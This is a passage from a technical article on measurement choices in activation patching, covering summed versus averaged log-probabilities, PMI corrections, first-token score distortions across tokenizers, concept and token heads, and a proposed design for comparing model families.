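| "5" after "1" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| "2" after "1" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| "0" after "12" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Margin from sums | 3.00 | −2.79 | −2.79 | 0.00 |
| Margin from averages | 0.94 | −1.46 | −1.85 | −0.16 |

The patch makes both numbers ten times less likely, so their relative probability stays the same. Restoration is zero when calculated from the sums, but using the averages makes the patch appear to favour 120. If the target were the longer answer, the same patch would appear to favour the target.

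Averaging has no effect on normalized restoration when the answers have equal length, because it divides all three margins by the same number. This applies to any pair of two-digit values, and most values in the chart study have two digits.

Averaging can also overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared summed and averaged log-probabilities for verbs whose singular form has two tokens and whose plural form has one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher average, probably because the second token is easy to predict from the first. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the second is certain, the complete word has a probability of 0.1, but the exponential of the average log-probability is about 0.32.

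Some researchers divide by the number of characters instead. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that this often ranked answers better than dividing by tokens on two benchmarks, but not in every setup. This helps with patching because "Marina" and "Marcus" each have six letters however the tokenizer splits them, so the probability of "Mar" would still cancel. For numbers with one token per digit, the two methods are the same.

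### Corrections for common wording

A good answer can get a low score because of its wording as well as its length. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out that different wordings of the same answer share a limited amount of probability. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may give "Bathtub" a high probability. If the only suitable option listed is "Whirlpool bath", it can score below an unsuitable but more common phrase.

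Their correction compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral prompt $d$, such as "the answer is:". They call it domain conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a)=\log P(a\mid x)-\log P(a\mid d)$$

Holtzman and colleagues tested it on more than a dozen multiple-choice datasets. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy, in percent, on three of them. COPA questions are about causes and effects, HellaSwag questions are about how a short text ends, and ARC-Easy questions are about school science.

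| Dataset | Sum | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

PMI did best on most of the datasets, but each of the three methods did best on at least one. More recent work hasn't found a method that always does best either. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods by how clearly and consistently they tracked models' progress during training. Dividing by the number of characters won 55% of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters. PMI separated these small models from chance well, but did so poorly for larger ones.

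The PMI correction doesn't change the differences between runs if the researcher computes it once, without a patch, and uses the same neutral prompt for all three runs. It then subtracts the same constant $k$ from every margin, so $k$ cancels in normalized restoration. A fixed bonus for each token would cancel for the same reason. A sum's bias towards short answers therefore doesn't affect normalized restoration as long as it is the same in all three runs.

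| Correction | Effect on normalized restoration |
|---|---|
| PMI with a fixed neutral prompt | None |
| Fixed bonus per token | None |
| Average per token, equal token counts | None |
| Average per token, unequal token counts | Changes it |
| Average per character, equal character counts | None |
| Average per character, unequal character counts | Changes it |
| End-of-answer token | Can change it |

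The constant still matters for determining which answer the patched model prefers. If $k$ is 1, a patched margin of 0.5 becomes −0.5, which changes the preferred answer but not the normalized restoration.

Different wordings of an answer still compete for probability even though the PMI correction cancels. If a patch moved probability from "Whirlpool bath" to "Bathtub", the score of "Whirlpool bath" would fall, although both wordings express the same idea. Adding up the probabilities of all valid wordings, as with the French words for "shop", addresses this directly. The problem should be small in the chart study because the prompt asks for an integer, which leaves few alternatives besides spelling the number out.

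### Answers the model would not write

Teacher forcing can give a good score to an answer the model would never produce. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited facts in Llama-3-8B with several methods, including ROME (Meng and colleagues). When the prompt included task instructions, ROME scored 0.930 with teacher forcing and 0.851 when the model had to continue from its own tokens.

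Where the answer ended had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues let the model generate answers without task instructions and had another model judge them. ROME succeeded 95.4% of the time when they cut each output to the length of the right answer, and 47.8% when they let the model generate until it stopped on its own. In one of their examples, the edited model correctly names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then keeps repeating the name. Such failures can't be detected if the end token is left out of the score.

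Their teacher-forced score is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the right earlier tokens, so an answer can earn credit for its later tokens even if the first prediction is wrong. By contrast, the exponential of a sequence log-probability, with the end token included, is the chance that the model would write exactly that answer if it sampled each token from its predicted distribution.

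The margin between two answers doesn't preserve this information, so a researcher should report the target's own score next to it, as with "New Delhi".

The direct test, letting the patched model generate an answer and checking for an exact match, is too coarse for small effects. Suppose the margin is 10 in the original run and −10 in the counterfactual run. Patching the body of the bar would raise the margin from −10 to −3.4 at Qwen's average restoration of 0.328, and to −0.2 at InternVL's 0.490. The counterfactual answer would still be ahead in both models, so exact match would probably show no effect from either patch.

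Qian and colleagues found the same weakness in accuracy as a measure of training progress. For the models with 2 billion parameters, the probability of the right answer was more informative than accuracy in 93% of comparisons and less informative in 6%. For larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%.

The two kinds of test can be used in sequence. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses teacher forcing to search for passages a model may have memorized, then keeps only those the model closely reproduces when it generates its own text. In a patching study, a researcher could likewise compute the margin for every patch, then generate answers for the patches with the largest effects.

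Niu and colleagues checked the models' written answers for the unpatched inputs, so the models do give both the original and counterfactual answers. For the patched runs, they scored only fixed candidates. In their last experiment, one chart might show a bar at 20, a second might show the same bar at 30, and a third might keep the original bar but double the scale, so that it reads 40. Combining the height from the second chart with the scale from the third should give 60, which is not the answer for either chart.

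They patched both features into the first chart's run and scored the four candidate values. In Qwen, the combined value scored highest in 90.8% of cases, with a normalized restoration of 0.803. When both features came from a single chart that already showed the combination, the figures were 99.6% and 0.867. InternVL's figures were 99.6% and 0.977 in both setups. The candidates all have two digits, so with one token per digit, neither length nor the "4" and "40" problem favours any of them.

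The percentages still don't show what the patched models would write. A model could give 60 the highest score of the four candidates but answer 50, which is not one of them. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is not the accuracy of freely generated answers. Generating one short answer for each of the 500 sets of charts would show how often the model's answer differs from its highest-scoring candidate.

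## How first-token scores can distort comparisons between model families

Suppose two models assign the same probability to every text. After one prompt, both give "Marina" a probability of 0.72 and "Marcus" 0.04. Model A has a single token for each name, and Model B splits both names after "Mar". The answer margin in both models is ln(0.72/0.04) = ln 18, or 2.89. The first-token logit difference is also 2.89 in Model A, but it is 0 in Model B.

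The two probabilities swap in the counterfactual run, and they are 0.48 and 0.24 in the run with the patch from the earlier example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First-token logit difference, original | 2.89 | 0 |
| First-token logit difference, counterfactual | −2.89 | 0 |
| First-token logit difference, patched | 0.69 | 0 |
| Restoration from first tokens | 0.62 | 0/0 |
| Restoration from the answer margin | 0.62 | 0.62 |

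A researcher with only the first-token scores would get a normal patching map for Model A and an empty one for Model B, and might conclude that the two models choose names in different places.

### False differences

In a real dataset, usually only some of the pairs share a first token. Suppose there are 100 pairs of names and the patch affects them all equally. In Model B, 30 pairs share their first token, and in the other 70 the first token determines the name. The patch then raises the average first-token logit difference by 3.58 in Model A and 2.51 in Model B.

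Normalization can correct this, depending on the order of the calculation. If the researcher averages the logit differences before normalizing, the colliding pairs add nothing to the numerator or the denominator, and Model B gets the right value of 0.62. If the researcher instead normalizes each pair separately and counts 0/0 as 0, Model B's average is 0.43. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the patch has a smaller effect in Model B.

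With the first-token log-probability, the small-gap problem affects only models like B. An unrelated shift of 0.03 changes restoration by 0.01 in Model A, where the gap is 2.89, but by 1.5 if the gap for "Mar" is 0.02. A few pairs with gaps this small can dominate an average.

Dropping the colliding pairs changes the sample. Suppose that in both models the patch restores 0.90 of the gap for the 30 pairs that collide in Model B and 0.40 for the other 70. Model A averages 0.55 over all 100 pairs, while Model B averages 0.40 over the 70 that remain. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) uses first-token accuracy for several word tasks in four models and drops word pairs that begin with the same token. If this rule was applied with each model's own tokenizer, the models were tested on somewhat different word lists. Researchers who have to drop a pair for one model should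 drop it for all of them.

The full margin removes these errors, but the two maps will still differ because a patch after the last layer can restore the whole name only in Model A. This difference is real, but it comes from how the tokenizers split the names, so it isn't evidence that the models choose between the names differently.

### Circuits that only look alike

First-token scores can also hide a real difference between models. Suppose two models both split Marianne into " Mari" and "anne", and the rival answer is Peter. The same kinds of heads promote " Mari" in both models. In one, a head at the end of the prompt carries the whole name forward. In the other, an induction head at " Mari" copies "anne" from earlier in the prompt. The first-token maps would match because the metric doesn't measure the prediction of "anne".

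Feucht and colleagues found heads of both kinds. Their prompts contain a string of random tokens followed by a name, then a line break and the same random tokens again, so the model should repeat the name next. In the counterfactual prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, including the name. The experiment had three steps:

1. Copy one attention head's output from the original run into the counterfactual run, at the last position before the repeated name.
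2. Force the name's first token.
3. Measure how much the patch raises the probability of the second token.

Heads that score high on this test are concept heads, which seem to carry the whole name. To find token heads, which copy one token at a time, Feucht and colleagues replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

They tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B with 1,024 names from CounterFact. The two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. The two types of head also attend to different tokens. For example, when Llama-2 is about to copy "window" + "p" + "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane".

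Feucht and colleagues calculated a score that corresponds to the usual first-token proxy, the effect on the name's first token, but did not use it. They assumed that it could not separate the two kinds of head because either kind can promote that token. The assumption is plausible, but they did not report testing it. One test would be to rank the heads by this score and count how many of each kind appear near the top.

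Single heads had small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2 raised the second token's probability by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next strongest. Ablating many heads together gives better evidence that token heads and concept heads have different functions. Without its top token heads, Llama-2 could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Without its top concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy text exactly. It could still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head can do it. The results for Pythia's token heads were less clear.

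These ablation tests show that two models could copy a name equally well while relying on different heads. Because the tests measured first-token accuracy, they don't show which heads produced the later tokens.

### How models produce the rest of a word

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single state in GPT-J reveals about later tokens. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model should write "New York". They copied the state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, added "New", and checked whether the model predicted "York". The prompt was made of ten vectors they had trained to bring out this kind of information.

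Accuracy on the second token peaked at over 48% in the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that predicts each token from only the previous one. Accuracy on the first token peaked at the last layer. For multi-token names, accuracy was 44%, 42% and 37% on the second, third and fourth tokens. GPT-J had predicted the first token correctly in every test case.

A trained prompt shows that the information is available in the state, but not that GPT-J uses it. In a normal run, the model can also attend to "Madison Square Garden" before writing "York". Still, the result suggests how first-token scores could make two models' maps look alike. If one model writes "New York" as a single token and another as two, patches at the last prompt position should strongly affect the first-token score up to the last layer in both. On the full margin, the second model should lose part of the effect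 in the late layers, where a patch comes too late to influence "York". This prediction is an inference from Pal and colleagues' results, and they did not test it.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (*From Tokens to Words*, 2024) studied how models assemble words that are split into several tokens. They took the state at the last token of such a word in Llama-2 7B and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model generated every token of the original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the whole word. One vector can therefore hold enough information to generate a word of several tokens, but in this test the vector stayed in the prompt, where the model could attend to it again before generating each new token.

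Models combine a word's tokens in their early layers. In two-token words, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then drops by up to 90%. Much of the remaining assembly happens in the MLP layers. Kaplan and colleagues split words like "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for the original word in the hidden states at "ing". They found it in 85% of cases, but in only 18% after removing the few MLP outputs that matched the whole word. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

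Model families differ in how many layers they need to assemble a word from its tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split one-token words in twelve models and patched states from a successfully assembled word into a run where assembly had failed. They measured how close the result came to the model's own state for the unsplit word. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10 layers. The number of tokens also matters. Llama-2 reached 80% by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words.

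Assembly could affect an answer from its third token onwards. To predict "la" in Marcella, for example, a model has to combine "Mar" and "cel". A first-token score can't detect differences in assembly between families, because it is measured before the model has processed any answer tokens. Busigin and Pinter tested only words in the input, so it is unknown whether assembly happens at the same depths in answers that a model generates.

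### What the last prompt position leaves out

These findings suggest which parts of a model researchers would miss by patching only the last prompt position. The table is inferred from separate experiments, since none of them tested all these parts together.

| Part of the model | First-token score | Full margin |
|---|---|---|
| Token head that promotes " Mari" at the end of the prompt | Detected | Detected |
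| Concept head at the end of the prompt that carries the whole name | Only its effect on " Mari" | Detected |
| Token head at " Mari" that copies "anne" | Missed | Missed |
| Layers that combine answer tokens already written | Missed | Missed |

To find the parts in the last two rows, the researcher also has to patch the answer positions. For Marianne and Peter, this means patching " Mari" only in the passes that force Marianne.

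Even that can fail with the usual prompts for indirect-object identification. Both names appear in the original and the counterfactual prompt, so a head that copies "anne" after " Mari" does the same thing in both runs. Patching it changes nothing, even if the model couldn't finish the name without it. Ablating the head would reveal its effect, and so would using a counterfactual prompt that leaves Marianne out, as in Feucht and colleagues' design.

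### Logit differences on different scales

Comparing effects across models is difficult even when every answer is one token. Logit differences cancel any shift common to all tokens, such as the one Wiegreffe and colleagues found in the last layer of OLMo 7B Instruct, but they don't cancel differences in scale between models.

A logit difference of 3 makes one token about 20 times as likely as the other in any model. But the logit difference doesn't measure how important a component is, because some models separate their answers by much larger logit differences than others. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that logit magnitudes differ even between models of similar size, which is partly why they also plot probabilities.

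Logit differences can also grow during training. OLMo 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about colours rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The logit differences between the answer letters were still small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, and widened substantially only with further training. A head that accounted for the same share of the difference throughout would seem to become more important.

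Normalized restoration removes a constant difference in scale. Suppose a second model is a copy of the first with every logit multiplied by 2.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original logit difference | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Counterfactual logit difference | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Patched logit difference | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Change from the patch | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| Restoration from logit differences | 0.70 | 0.70 |
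| Restoration from probabilities | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The last row is calculated as if the two answers share all the probability. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but normalizing them doesn't remove the difference in scale, because they don't rise in proportion to the logits.

The factor of 2 cancels from the logit differences only because it is the same in all three runs. A patch can change the factor by changing the size of the residual stream, which the model rescales before computing the logits. The cancellation can also fail for longer answers, because doubling every logit doesn't exactly double the log-probabilities after the answers diverge.

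Two models with the same restoration can also give different answers the higher logit. A restoration of 0.5 puts the target ahead by 2 in a model whose original and counterfactual logit differences are 6 and −2, but behind by 2 in a model where they are 2 and −6.

### A comparison that separates mechanism from measurement

None of the studies described so far combines all the checks needed to tell these explanations apart. The following design is a proposal based on their results.

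1. Choose the prompts and answers before looking at how any tokenizer splits them, and use the same ones for every model. If one model fails on an item, drop it for all the models and report how many items each model caused to be dropped.
2. For each model, record the number of tokens in both answers and the point of divergence. Report results separately for each combination.
3. Calculate the full answer margin, including where the answer ends, and the first-token logit difference from the same patches.
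4. Let the patched model generate an answer for at least a sample of the patches, and report how often it writes the target, the distractor or something else.
5. Patch the answer tokens that both runs share, as well as the prompt.

If two families differ on first-token scores but agree on the full margin, the difference came from the metric. If they also differ on the margin, the next step is to compare them on the items whose answers both tokenizers keep as single tokens. A difference that remains there can't come from how the answers are split. Xu found such differences between Pythia and two OLMo models when every word in the prompts was a single token. If the families differ only on the split answers, the tokenizer may have changed how the model does the task, or those names may be harder. Grouping the items by split can't distinguish these explanations, because rare names are more likely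 to be split.

Checking generated answers guards against a different mistake. Llama-3 seemed unable to compare years on the greater-than prompts until Haklay and colleagues saw that it was producing whitespace.

### Forcing an unusual split

A control within one model can help separate a name's difficulty from its tokenization. Model A normally writes "Marina" and "Marcus" as single tokens, but a researcher can force it to read and score them in pieces, if its vocabulary contains those pieces. The weights and the names stay the same. Two different splits are better than one:

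| Tokens of the two answers | First-token logit difference |
|---|---|
| "Marina" and "Marcus" | Compares the whole names |
| "Mari" + "na" and "Marc" + "us" | Compares the first pieces |
| "Mar" + "ina" and "Mar" + "cus" | Always 0 |

The researcher would calculate normalized restoration from the full margin for all three rows. Any difference between the first two rows would come from using unusual tokens. Any difference between the last two would come mainly from the later point of divergence, because both rows use unusual splits of the same length.

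The best evidence on how models handle unusual token splits comes from tests on prompts. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) randomly split prompts into other valid tokens and tested three models on six tasks in 27 languages. The table gives each model's average loss as a percentage of its normal score.

| Model | Random splits | One character per token |
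|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

So the control could create a new difference between families, because the same treatment reduces Llama's performance about twice as much as Qwen's or Gemma's. A researcher should therefore first compare each model with its own normal run, rather than comparing forced-split scores directly across models. Longer inputs don't explain most of the loss, which largely persisted when Ghosh and Jyothi kept the token count within 5% of normal on one task. English was more robust than most other languages, and splits close to the normal one did less damage, which gives English names split into two pieces an advantage.

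Fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the accuracy loss on randomly split prompts. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen on up to 30 versions of each example with different splits and call this an effective mitigation. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly split prompts, but it also rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal prompts, and the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%.

Even within English, how a word is split affects whether the model recognizes it. Busigin and Pinter ranked artificially split words by how closely the model's state matched its state for the unsplit word. In the top fifth, Llama-2's most likely next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. Llama-2 read "ad" + "vanced" correctly but seemed to treat the "d" in "advance" + "d" as the start of a new word. Since the names in this control also exist as single tokens, a researcher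 could use the same comparison to reject splits the model doesn't recognize.

All these results concern text that a model reads, and predicting an unusual piece may be harder than reading one. Model A was trained with "Marina" as one token, so it may give "ina" a very low probability after "Mar". The researcher should check that the unpatched margin still favours Marina in the original run and Marcus in the counterfactual run. If either check fails, the forced split can't serve as a control for that pair.

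Experimenters must also choose whether to split the names in the prompt. If "Marina" stays whole there, a token head at the forced "Mar" has no earlier "Mar" to copy from, so the control disables one of the two routes that Feucht and colleagues describe. Splitting the prompt name too restores that route but makes the prompt harder for the model to process. In a test by Kaplan and colleagues, splitting one-token country names in two lowered Llama-2's accuracy on their capitals from 95% to 88%. Running both versions would show whether the result depends on this choice.

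The reverse control would give a split name its own token. Kaplan and colleagues added new tokens to Llama-2 for words that it normally splits, and trained only the new entries. On Arabic text, the model predicted the new token correctly 40.2% of the time, while the original model predicted the word's first token correctly 41.3% of the time. On English Wikipedia text, the figures were 17.1% and 32.2%, so the new tokens would be a poor substitute for many English names.
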